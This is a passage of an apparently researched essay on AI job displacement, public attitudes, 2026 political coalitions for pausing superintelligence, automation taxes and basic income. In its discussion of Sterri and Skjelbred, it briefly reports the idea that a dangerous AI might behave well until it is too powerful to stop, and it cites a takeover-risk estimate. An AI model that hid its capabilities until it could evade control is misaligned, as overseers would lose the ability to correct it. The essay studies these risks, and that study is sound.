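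This conclusion is too broad to apply to a campaign about lost jobs, which would use the pessimistic statement. That statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign. When the researchers analysed each country separately, the falls in willingness after the other two statements were significant only in the United States. The messages' effects on policy preferences had disappeared about two months later, when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again. A speech about job losses apparently changes people's stated policy preferences for a while but doesn't lead them to do more about the issue.

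About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Distrust may discourage some people from acting, since those who expect AI to replace workers also tend to be less satisfied with democracy.

The messages also had a less focused effect on policy views than Anelli's videos. People who read the pessimistic statement were more supportive of taxing robots than those who read the optimistic one, but all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution and for constraints on big technology companies. The paper's discussion plays this down and concludes that the messages did not increase demand for either. The studies may differ because of what participants saw. A worker who watches a machine do their own task learns something about their own future, whereas a politician's speech about the economy is easy to forget. If so,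 demand for restraint could grow as people encounter AI at work, even if politicians rarely talk about it.

Neither study included a direct question about frontier development. Battiston and colleagues offered nine policies, and the closest was stronger regulation of AI and social media, which could mean anything from labels on fake videos to a limit on training.

### How many people want AI to slow down?

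In a May 2026 survey for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slow. The parties differed little, with 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans choosing "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, while 16% were unsure.

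Job fears alone don't explain these majorities. Among people who are very worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on, 74% are pessimistic about its long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who aren't worried at all. But adults under 30 worry more about those jobs than older people do, with 60% at least somewhat worried, and they are the least likely to think AI is moving too fast, at 64%. That figure is 79% among people aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired, so something besides their own employment must be bothering them.

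People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a law to slow it down. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* comes closer to measuring support for such a law. In the summer of 2025, 67% of 1,509 Americans surveyed favoured a temporary pause on developing AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it. Respondents were told that some experts had proposed the idea but were given no argument against it, so support would probably fall during a real campaign.

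The wording of that question also covers both kinds of worry. AI that outperforms humans at most tasks would alarm both a bookkeeper who expects to lose her job and a researcher who expects to lose control of the AI, so they can give the same answer for different reasons. A campaigner who wants a majority doesn't need to know which reason is more common. The reasons matter later, when a government offers something that addresses only one of them, such as generous redundancy pay for bookkeepers.

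### The alliances of 2026

In 2026, campaigners tried to organise these worries into one movement. In January, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, brought together a broad group in New Orleans. The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions, then in most jobs and decision-making roles. The declaration presents job loss and loss of control as stages of one process, much as the theory of gradual disempowerment does.

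The declaration is more specific about control than about jobs. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before development, and powerful ones would need an off switch. On the economy, it calls for broadly shared prosperity and democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work, but doesn't specify any tax, benefit or employment rules.

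*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has signatories from organized labor, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation. Pause AI and ControlAI, two groups that campaign against the development of superintelligence, also signed. The declaration did not commit signatories to much, because they only had to agree with the spirit of its principles.

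The Future of Life Institute hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The speakers included Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, would join them. Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and shut young people out of work. He called for a treaty rather than a jobs programme, and asked Trump to negotiate one with China's president, Xi Jinping, that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

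Bannon agreed that AI needed stronger oversight, but he called for executive action because he thought Congress would take too long. He also wanted to cut China off from American computer chips. That may be hard to combine with a treaty, since China has less reason to sign one with a country that is trying to stop it from building AI at all. The day after the event, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also backed a pause on advanced AI.

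Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House of Representatives, unveiled a bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced systems and get its approval before releasing them. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

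Sanders had used job losses to argue for a pause, but the bill he proposed with Casar has no provisions on jobs or incomes. It might still protect jobs because of how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the proposal, includes AI that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and an employer would need a system like that to replace most of an office. The definition is so wide that a regulator might have to decide whether it already covers models on the market.

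Some of the bill's supporters worry about catastrophe rather than employment. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Cappelletti also judged that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

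The coalition was also not fully united behind the bill, which includes prison sentences. The Alliance for Secure AI had signed the declaration, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Unions and data centres

Unions have more members and more political experience than the groups that campaign about extinction, so their support could matter a great deal. The AFL-CIO alone represents nearly 15 million workers. But unions mostly want workplace rules. SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI* describes a programme to oppose AI surveillance and unjust layoffs and to keep human oversight of employment decisions. AI safety researchers also want human oversight, but they mean that people should be able to stop a dangerous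 model, while unions mean that a person rather than software should decide whom to fire. An alliance between them could therefore agree on "human oversight" while its members ask for different laws.

Data centres divide unions further. Companies need them to train frontier models and to run AI for customers, so limiting their construction would restrain both frontier development and displacement. Sanders proposed a national moratorium in March 2026. The findings in the draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begin with warnings about catastrophic consequences from AI. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*, the moratorium would last until Congress passed a law ensuring Americans' "safety and prosperity", a condition that combines both aims.

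Building a data centre gives electricians, pipefitters and construction labourers several years of well-paid work, and building-trades unions have often supported the projects. Actors and call-centre workers earn nothing from the construction and may lose work to the AI that runs in the data centres. The two groups' unions may belong to the same federation, which then has difficulty taking a clear position on a moratorium.

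The division also affects how much influence unions could have over frontier development. A screenwriters' strike hurts film studios, which don't train the most capable models, whereas electricians who refused to wire data centres would hurt the companies that do. The workers with the most direct leverage over frontier development are therefore among those who earn the most from it while construction lasts.

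### Safety rules or job rules?

Some evidence supports safety advocates' fear that an alliance with workers will produce laws that do not address frontier development. In spring 2026, more than 40 organisations signed a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists among them the AFL-CIO, the Service Employees International Union and the Writers Guild of America West, as well as Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, which have all campaigned for AI safety rules. In the letter, the organisations address discrimination, privacy, surveillance and economic stability at work, and ask that states remain free to pass stronger rules. They do not request testing, licensing or limits on the training of powerful models.

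A safety group gives up little by signing such a letter, and doing so may help keep unions in the alliance. As is usual in alliances, both sides have endorsed demands that matter more to the other. But the unions' demands are more likely to become rules, because unions can obtain some of them without Congress. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, writers won limits on how studios could use AI in scripts, and actors won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of themselves. Those contracts protect people's work but don't limit how capable a model anyone may train.

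The Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, shows that concern about jobs does not have to crowd out concern about existential risk. Sanders talks constantly about workers, yet the bill is almost entirely about catastrophe, and he put economic measures into separate legislation. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, describes a June bill that would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Campaigning on both subjects but legislating on each separately avoids a joint bill that would lose the support of everyone who dislikes either half. However, it also allows Congress to pass the popular bill and neglect the other.

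Legislators' proposals are weaker evidence than the laws they pass, and Congress had passed neither a ban on superintelligence nor a broad law on AI and jobs when these campaigns began. The Biden order is the best American example of a government acting on both subjects at once, but Biden did not have to bargain for votes to issue it. A bill that started with both kinds of provision and went through a legislature would be a better test. If legislators dropped the rules on frontier models during negotiation but kept the rules on layoffs, the advocates' fear would be justified.

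Safety groups can reduce that danger by deciding beforehand which provisions they need in return for their support. A law that made employers give six months' notice before replacing staff with AI might be worth having. But if safety groups praised it as a law on dangerous AI, legislators could claim to have dealt with that problem, even though the law would place no new requirements on the companies training the most capable models.

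## Does a basic income change the incentives to build and deploy AI?

A government can compensate people for their losses from AI even if it doesn't restrain the technology, and basic income is the best-known way to do so. According to CBS News, Sam Altman has written that a basic income could become necessary as technology eliminates "traditional jobs". It would help with both displacement and existential risk if it also slowed the race to build more powerful models, but it would add to existential risk if it sped up that race.

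A basic income and the tax that funds it can have different effects. Suppose two countries each pay every adult $1,000 a month, one funding it with a general sales tax and the other with a tax on the chips in data centres. An AI company would care much more about the tax on chips.

Deployment and frontier development also depend on different decisions. A call centre considers whether a chatbot is cheaper than its staff, while an AI lab decides how much to spend on training its next model. A policy could change the call centre's decision without changing the lab's.

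### Why firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms facing a decision like the call centre's would keep replacing workers even if they could all see that workers who lose their wages buy less. The paper's explanation is that a firm keeps everything it saves by automating, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

Their model describes an industry of N identical firms whose workers spend part of their wages on the industry's products. A person does a task for a wage w and AI does it for a cost c, so a firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so the cost of fitting AI to the next task rises with the share a of tasks already automated, and equals k × a.

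Each automated task also takes some spending out of the industry. This loss, l, is the wage, multiplied by the share of it that the displaced worker doesn't get back through a new job or benefits, multiplied by the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. If the wage is 1, displaced workers get back 30% of what they lost, and workers spend half their income in the industry, then:

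l = 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

The firms divide the industry's sales equally, so a firm that automates a task bears only l/N of this loss. It continues until the saving, minus its own part of the lost sales, no longer covers the cost of integrating the next task:

share each firm automates = (s − l/N) / k

If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss:

share that is best for all firms = (s − l) / k

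Suppose there are four firms, AI costs 0.3 per task, and k is 1. The saving is then 0.7. Each firm automates 0.7 − 0.35/4 = 0.6125, or about 61% of its tasks, although 0.7 − 0.35 = 35% would be best for all of them.

Owners lose from this as well as workers. If four firms each have 100 tasks and all automate 35% of them, each firm's profit rises by about 6.1 times the wage for one task. If all four automate 61%, the gain is only about 2.7 times that wage. But a firm that stops at 35% while its three rivals go on to 61% ends up worse off than if no firm had automated, by about 0.8 times that wage. It loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs and gives up some of the savings that would have offset those lost sales.

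More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the entire loss of sales itself. With a very large number of firms, each would automate nearly 70%, twice the best level. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas define "best" by the owners' profits alone, so a government that also cared about wages would want even less automation.

### What a basic income does in this model

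A basic income changes neither the 61% nor the 35%. Suppose the payments lead people to spend an extra 20 on the industry's products. Each of the four firms gets 5 of this however much it automates, so every firm is richer but its most profitable choice stays the same. A tax on profits doesn't change the figures either, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profits still makes the most money by choosing whatever gives the highest profit before tax.

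An automation tax does change the decision, because a firm pays it on each task it moves from a person to a machine. Each firm already bears a quarter of the lost sales, so the tax has to cover the other three quarters:

tax per task = l × (1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.2625

The firm's calculation becomes 0.7 − 0.2625 − 0.0875 = 0.35, and it stops at 35%.

Less obviously, support for displaced workers can lead firms to automate more. Suppose better unemployment benefits raise the share of lost wages that workers get back from 30% to 60%. The spending lost per automated task, l, then falls from 0.35 to 0.2. The firms as a group would now do best by automating 50% of tasks, but each automates 0.7 − 0.2/4 = 65%.

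| Policy | Each firm automates | Best for all firms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 35% | 26 points |
| Basic income | 61% | 35% | 26 points |
| 20% tax on profits | 61% | 35% | 26 points |
| Automation tax of 0.2625 per task | 35% | 35% | none |
| Replacing 60% of lost wages instead of 30% | 65% | 50% | 15 points |

The benefits narrow the gap because layoffs do less damage to sales. They also increase automation, because the risk of losing customers had been holding firms back a little. An economist who wants to reduce waste would welcome the narrower gap, but the extra automation would disappoint anyone who hopes that helping workers will slow the spread of AI. The benefits may still be worthwhile for the people who receive them.

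### How far the result reaches

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say in their summary that a basic income can't eliminate the excess automation, but they qualify this in their section on basic income, writing that the result "should not be read as a verdict on all UBI designs". They model a basic income as a payment from general government revenue that adds a fixed amount to the industry's sales. Their model leaves out how the government raises the money, what other benefits it cuts, and whether people with a basic income ask for higher wages.

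Under the same formulas, the results depend on how the government funds the basic income. If a payroll tax funded the payments and made people 5% more expensive to employ, the saving from automating a task would rise from 0.7 to 0.75, and each firm would automate about 66% of its tasks. If the government abolished unemployment benefits to pay for the basic income, displaced workers might get back only 10% of their lost wages. Firms would then automate slightly less, about 59%, but the best level would fall to 25%, so the gap between the two would grow.

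A basic income can also increase automation by attracting new firms, because the extra spending raises profits. If a fifth firm enters the industry, each firm bears a fifth of the lost sales instead of a quarter, and automates 63%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this an unintended side effect, though it is small in this example.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument depends on displaced workers having less to spend. If AI led them to better-paid jobs, each automated task would add to the industry's sales, and firms would automate too little because their rivals would get most of the benefit. The right policy would then be to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think displaced workers are unlikely to end up in better-paid jobs, since people who lost their jobs in past waves of displacement suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

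Nobody has yet confirmed the model with data, so it gives reason to suspect that firms will automate too much but doesn't show that they already do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall while many firms lay people off, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They acknowledge that this test would require faster and larger displacement than has happened so far.

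An automation tax would also be harder to run than the formula suggests. Tax officials would have to find out how many tasks each firm had automated, which is difficult when a firm just stops hiring. Payroll and purchasing records would help, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even a roughly accurate tax would do some good. But a country that acted alone could push automation abroad, so they think governments may need to coordinate or impose a matching tax on imports.

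The model's most important limitation for studying existential risk is that it contains no AI labs. Firms buy AI at a fixed price, and nobody decides whether to train a more capable system. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that adding AI development could make the problem worse, because firms racing to automate may put more money into AI that replaces people than into AI that helps them. Their suggestion concerns the kind of AI companies build, not how a basic income would affect the pace of frontier development.

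### What cash trials measure

Trials of cash payments can show how people respond to the money. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on one of the most thorough trials, run with the research organisation OpenResearch. Two non-profits paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people in Texas and Illinois, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty line. That income limit made this a guaranteed income for poorer adults rather than a basic income.

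The larger payments raised household income by about 40% at first. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, which averaged about 30 hours, and their participation in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Each dollar of payments reduced a household's other income by about 28 cents.

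Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. They did not find better jobs, judging by their answers to detailed questions about working conditions. The effect on work may be larger for younger people. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to be employed, but finds no statistically significant effect for people over 30. OpenResearch treats this comparison as exploratory.

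Smaller payments seem to have had less effect on employment. Vivalt and colleagues describe two programmes that had no significant effect, one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for less than a year, and another that gave low-income new mothers $333 a month. Better measurement may explain part of the difference from the OpenResearch study, which used employers' records. These appear to show a larger effect than surveys alone.

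These findings matter for deployment if they hold across a whole economy. If millions of people wanted to work an hour or two less, employers might have to pay more to fill their shifts. A 5% wage rise would increase automation in the four-firm example to about 66%, much as the payroll tax did. The trial can't show whether this would happen, because its 1,000 recipients, spread over 19 counties, are too few to change what employers pay. Vivalt and colleagues say these economy-wide effects need further research.

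We can learn even less from the trial about AI labs. The non-profits spent about $12 million a year on the larger payments, far too little to change the market for AI. No company paid a new tax to fund them. The trial ended in October 2023, before today's AI agents were in wide use, and its results come mainly from 2022 and 2023.

A larger trial would not fully solve the problem. If every adult in Illinois received $1,000 a month and nobody in Texas did, researchers could compare wages and hiring in the two states. But people in both states would use models from the same few labs, so researchers would have no unaffected labs for comparison. It might be more useful to study how AI companies change their spending on chips and research when a country announces a basic income or a tax to fund one.

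### What frontier labs are competing for

A lab's reasons for training a model differ from a call centre's reasons for using one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that gets ahead has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three hoped to gain, but when a lab weighs the danger it adds, it counts only its own potential losses, not those of the other two.

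This is the same kind of mistake as in the layoff model, where each firm ignores the sales its rivals lose. But those firms automate to save wages, while Gan's labs mainly want to be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering. If they race, they take 18 months to reach the goal, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

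These numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, and also tries a lower risk of 25%. Gan considers two reasons the labs go so fast: they are competing for a prize, and each lab doesn't count all the danger it adds. Removing the contest first eliminates more than 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule in the main case, and 69% in the lower-risk case. The contest accounts for less of the difference if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, but averaged over the two orders it still accounts for 65% in the main case and 44% in the lower-risk case.

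A basic income would not directly change a lab's chance of winning, the size of the prize, or the share of the danger that the lab takes into account. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, it doesn't slow the race because each lab still gains as much by speeding up.

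A tax could make more difference, depending on what it took. If it took the same share of everything a lab stood to gain, whether the lab won or lost, it would cancel out of the lab's decision, as the profit tax does in the layoff model. If it took most of the extra profit that goes to the winner, coming first would be worth less, and the labs would have less reason to hurry. That effect would come entirely from the tax, and would be the same if the government never paid the money out to people.

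A tax on the winner's profits would slow labs down today only if they also believed that the government would collect it. The tax would be due after the race, when the winner may own the most powerful technology in the world and employ many lobbyists, and might persuade the government to drop the tax.

An automation tax would affect AI labs by reducing how much AI their customers buy. In the four-firm example, the tax cuts automation from 61% to 35%, so the firms buy 43% less AI. Labs would earn less and might have to buy fewer chips for training. But in Gan's model and in practice, labs use the same computing power for research and for serving customers. A sudden fall in demand could therefore leave a lab with spare chips, which it could use to train its next model sooner. Over several years, the lost income would probably matter more than the spare chips, unless investors replaced it because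 they cared mainly about which lab would win the AI race.

Gan's model can't settle this, because the prize that labs compete for doesn't include income from serving customers. No published study appears to have directly tested whether a basic income speeds up or slows down frontier development. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys a wide range of proposals for sharing the gains from AI, but leaves the economy's effect on the pace and direction of AI development to future research.

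Growiec and colleagues note that no country has permanently introduced a basic income, and nobody has observed how an AI lab responds to a national one. We therefore have only indirect arguments, based on simple models of incentives, which suggest that the payment by itself would have little effect on frontier labs.

### How the choice of tax matters

Growiec and colleagues emphasise that the effects of a basic income depend on who pays for it. The possible taxes would also affect AI very differently. A tax on consumption would fall on nearly everyone and give labs little reason to change their plans. A tax on wages would make workers more expensive relative to machines. A "token tax", which charges for the use of AI models, would discourage deployment but might not apply to a model still in training.

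Taxes on computing power affect frontier development most directly, because training requires large numbers of chips. Growiec and colleagues also describe a proposal to cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits to build them, and share the revenue among citizens. The cap would limit AI training even if the government distributed none of the revenue, but only if it covered the chips that frontier labs use and other countries didn't make up the shortfall.

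A tax raises less money when it succeeds in discouraging what it taxes. At 35% automation, the tax of 0.2625 per task brings in about 9% of what the firms used to spend on wages. If the firms had ignored the tax and stayed at 61%, it would have brought in about 16%. A government that needed the money for monthly payments might prefer a lower rate that kept more firms automating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would instead spend the revenue on retraining, so that displaced workers earned more and the tax could fall over time.

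Companies may also respond by leaving. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models the world economy as 17 regions, in which firms choose between older methods and new ones that use more capital and less labour. Firms tend to adopt the new methods where workers are expensive and capital is cheap. Benzell and Ye then assume that automation advances ten times faster than usual and that the United States pays a basic income of $5,000 a year.

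A basic income leaves the lowest-earning 76% of Americans better off when a progressive income tax, a consumption tax or the existing mix of personal taxes pays for it. Higher earners are worse off, and by 2050 the economy is about 2 to 3% smaller than it would have been. When a corporate income tax pays for the basic income and no other country follows, everyone is worse off. Benzell and Ye write that "AI-empowered businesses will simply depart", taking the tax base with them. They give no figures for this case, so we can't tell how high the tax would have to be before firms left.

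The businesses that leave are firms that use AI, not labs that train it. A bank could move its automated back office abroad, but a frontier lab might find it harder to move its researchers, data centres and access to advanced chips. If a lab did leave, the country would lose revenue and the world would be no safer, because the lab could keep training elsewhere. The move might even increase the danger if it put the lab out of reach of a government that would have tested or licensed its models.

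A minimum tax rate shared between countries would give companies less reason to leave. Governments could also base companies' contributions on their sales in the country, an approach Growiec and colleagues mention in connection with public investment funds. An AI company that moved its headquarters to a tax haven would then still owe money on what it sold to Americans. Such a tax would raise revenue without driving labs away, but it would not necessarily slow them down.

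### How much money AI companies could provide

The AI industry is still much too small to fund a basic income by itself. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The United States has about 260 million adults. A 5% levy on that revenue would give each of them about $10 a year:

5% × $50 billion = $2.5 billion

$2.5 billion / 260 million = $9.62

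Paying each adult $1,000 a month would cost more than 1,200 times as much:

$12,000 × 260 million = $3.12 trillion

Even if the government could take all of OpenAI's revenue without reducing it, each adult would get only about $16 a month. A 5% levy on AI companies' revenue would cover the whole cost of a basic income only if that revenue reached about $62 trillion a year, more than twice the size of the American economy. The true burden of a basic income is lower than its total cost because many people would pay about as much in extra tax as they received, but the government would still have to collect the money from someone.

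It is hard to fund a basic income and restrain frontier development with the same tax. A tax that could raise $3 trillion today would have to fall on most of the economy, so AI labs would pay only a small part of it. A tax aimed at labs could be heavy enough to slow them but would pay for very little. A government that wanted both could use two taxes, or limit training directly and fund the payments from general taxation.

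AI might eventually produce enough profit to fund a basic income. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) calculates that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation at the tasks it takes over for its profits to pay every American adult $12,000 a year, even if it created no new jobs. The payments would cost about 11% of GDP. AI would reach that level by about 2028 if its productivity doubled every year from 2025, or by about 2052 if it doubled every ten years.

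The answer doesn't survive a check of the paper's own figures. Nayebi assumes that the public receives 14.5% of AI profits, roughly the effective rate of American corporate tax, and that costs use up at least half of this. Even if AI capital earned all the income in the economy, the public would then receive at most:

14.5% × 50% × 100% = 7.25% of GDP

No improvement in AI could turn that into 11% of GDP. At today's tax rate, payments of $12,000 would be affordable only if the economy grew enough to make them a smaller share of GDP.

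A larger public share would make the payments easier to fund. If the public received a third of AI profits and costs still took half, AI capital would have to earn about two thirds of all income to fund the payments. Nayebi estimates that AI would then need to be about three times as productive as earlier automation. This is at least possible, but people would earn a far smaller share of total income than they do now. Nayebi also takes the speed of AI progress as given, so the paper can't show whether collecting a third of the profits would slow it.

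Funding the payments this way would also make the government more dependent on the companies it regulates. In Nayebi's model, profits are highest when one company dominates, so a monopoly makes the payments easier to fund than competition does. Tighter oversight makes them harder to fund if it raises companies' costs. With the public share at 14.5%, raising costs from 50% to 75% of AI profits increases the required productivity from about five to about eight times that of earlier automation. Both figures are affected by the error in the headline result, but higher costs still raise the required productivity, because money spent on testing and safety research is not available for payments.

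## Does a basic income change the political pressure to restrain AI?

A basic income probably wouldn't change firms' reasons to automate, but it could change what voters and governments want from AI policy. People who receive a payment may stop objecting to the technology that took their jobs. If AI companies fund the payment, the people who live on it may want those companies to grow. Either change would make limits on frontier development harder to pass. But people who aren't worried about the rent may find it easier to support caution about a distant danger.

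### The case for letting workers get angry

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that helping workers could be bad for safety. They want a lasting international ban on research into advanced AI, and they ask how campaigners could win one. Three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, had suggested that safety advocates let some AI accidents happen, instead of trying to prevent them all, and turn the public's alarm into demands for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies can pass off a small accident as a glitch they know how to fix, and that a very large one may come too late for anyone to respond. They add that there may be no warning at all if a dangerous system behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

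They propose using job losses instead. Mass unemployment is hard to dismiss as a glitch, and it affects people who would never join a campaign about superintelligence, such as union members and small business owners. They expect labour movements to organise across borders better than a small elite of AI safety groups. If workers in many countries demanded that governments freeze AI before it took more jobs, the freeze would also protect humanity from extinction, whatever its supporters' reasons.

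The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, new ones have time to appear, politicians can calm people with small concessions, and each person who loses a job may blame themselves for not learning new skills. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," Sterri and Skjelbred write. In a footnote, they list basic income, labour protections and taxes on AI deployment among the policies that reduce the social costs of automation. They suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might have to oppose such policies and even support faster automation.

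Sterri and Skjelbred also describe how this could go wrong. Skilled people who lost their jobs might be more willing to use AI for attacks. Economic turmoil could bring authoritarians to power, who would be less likely to cooperate on a ban. It could also increase international tension, and with it the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Campaigners would therefore want enough unemployment to alarm people but not enough to destroy democracy. They think this balance may be easy to find for now, because businesses have been slow to adopt AI. Slow adoption leaves room for more automation, but it doesn't mean anyone could stop the process at the right level.

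The earlier example of a weakened government gives an idea of how much the plan would have to achieve. In that example, income support during mass displacement lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.45 percentage points, because it made the government less likely to be weak when it mattered. Suppose a ban would lower the risk by 3 points. Withholding support would then reduce the total risk only if it raised the chance of a ban by more than 15 percentage points:

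0.45 / 3 = 0.15

Both figures are invented, but anyone who wants to withhold help from unemployed people for humanity's sake has to believe the gain is larger than the loss.

Sterri and Skjelbred reject the gentler option of slowing automation. They argue that it would be hard to build a coalition before workers felt threatened. They also argue that a ban on deploying AI would let research continue, so much more capable models would reach the economy all at once when the ban eventually ended. They acknowledge that a ban led by workers might stop alignment research too, if people came to see that research as a step towards the machines that would replace them.

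One ethical objection is that some people would suffer so that others could use their anger. Sterri and Skjelbred grant that the strategy is "ethically dubious", but consider it better than letting accidents happen. It is normally acceptable for firms to replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, partly because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run.

This argument defends the firm better than it defends the campaigner. A firm that automates doesn't need its former workers to be miserable, and it would lose little if they got generous benefits. But a campaigner who opposes those benefits is relying on the workers' misery for the plan to succeed. If the campaigner then won a permanent ban, the workers would also miss many of the long-run gains that are supposed to justify automation.

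The plan would also be awkward to carry out, because a group that had lobbied against unemployment benefits would struggle to win unions' trust. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore imagine some safety advocates speeding up automation while others build the coalition against it. They leave open whether this arrangement could stay secret.

Dangerous systems may also arrive before mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that AI companies have to sell each generation of models to persuade investors to fund the next, so AI should spread through the economy before it threatens anyone's survival. Investors seem more patient than this suggests. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, says OpenAI and Anthropic attract tens of billions of dollars in revenue while spending hundreds of billions of investors' money on computers and energy. Revenue can also grow without mass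 unemployment if customers use AI to help their staff.

As of late 2026, the clearest job losses are among young people in certain occupations. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover by late 2029. On that timetable, a movement of unemployed workers would have about three years to form, win national bans and get governments to agree on an international ban.

### Does compensation lower opposition?

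The argument for withholding help assumes that compensation makes people less opposed to whatever harmed them. Much of the evidence comes from international trade. In *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998), the economist Dani Rodrik compared more than 100 countries and found that those that traded more tended to have larger governments, especially where trade exposed them to more risk. His explanation was that government spending protects people from the shocks that come with open markets. The pattern fits the idea that such spending makes trade acceptable to voters, but it doesn't prove that they would otherwise have rejected it.

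Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme, gives more direct evidence. Congress created it in 1962, at President Kennedy's request, to help workers who lost their jobs to imports. The AFL-CIO supported the lower tariffs that came with it. Very few workers received help in the programme's first years, and by the early 1970s the federation had turned against free trade.

Yotam Margalit later studied the programme's effect on elections in *Costly Jobs* (2011). He found that voters punished the sitting president more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other lost jobs. But between 2000 and 2004, this effect was smaller in places where the government had approved more of the affected workers for training and income support. The help seems to have softened voters' reaction, though voting for the president doesn't necessarily mean supporting trade.

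Compensation can also end after the opposition has faded. In July 2022, Congress let the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme's power to approve new groups of workers expire, while most of the imports that had displaced workers continued. People who accept a payment in place of a limit on AI would face the same risk, since a later government could cancel the payment much more easily than it could undo the automation.

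Research on automation has mostly examined a different question, which is how people react when they learn that machines are replacing workers. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, conducted in March 2022. Some read a news story in which a factory's new technology would put up to 150 people out of work. Others read that the technology would eliminate some jobs, create others and perhaps lower prices. The rest saw tables with figures for jobs, wages and prices.

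People who read only about the losses rated the fairness of the firm's decision 3.23 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.37 among people who saw the tables and 3.68 among those who read a vague description of gains and losses. Prices mattered most, with an average of 3.52 when the product became 50% cheaper and 3.19 when its price stayed the same.

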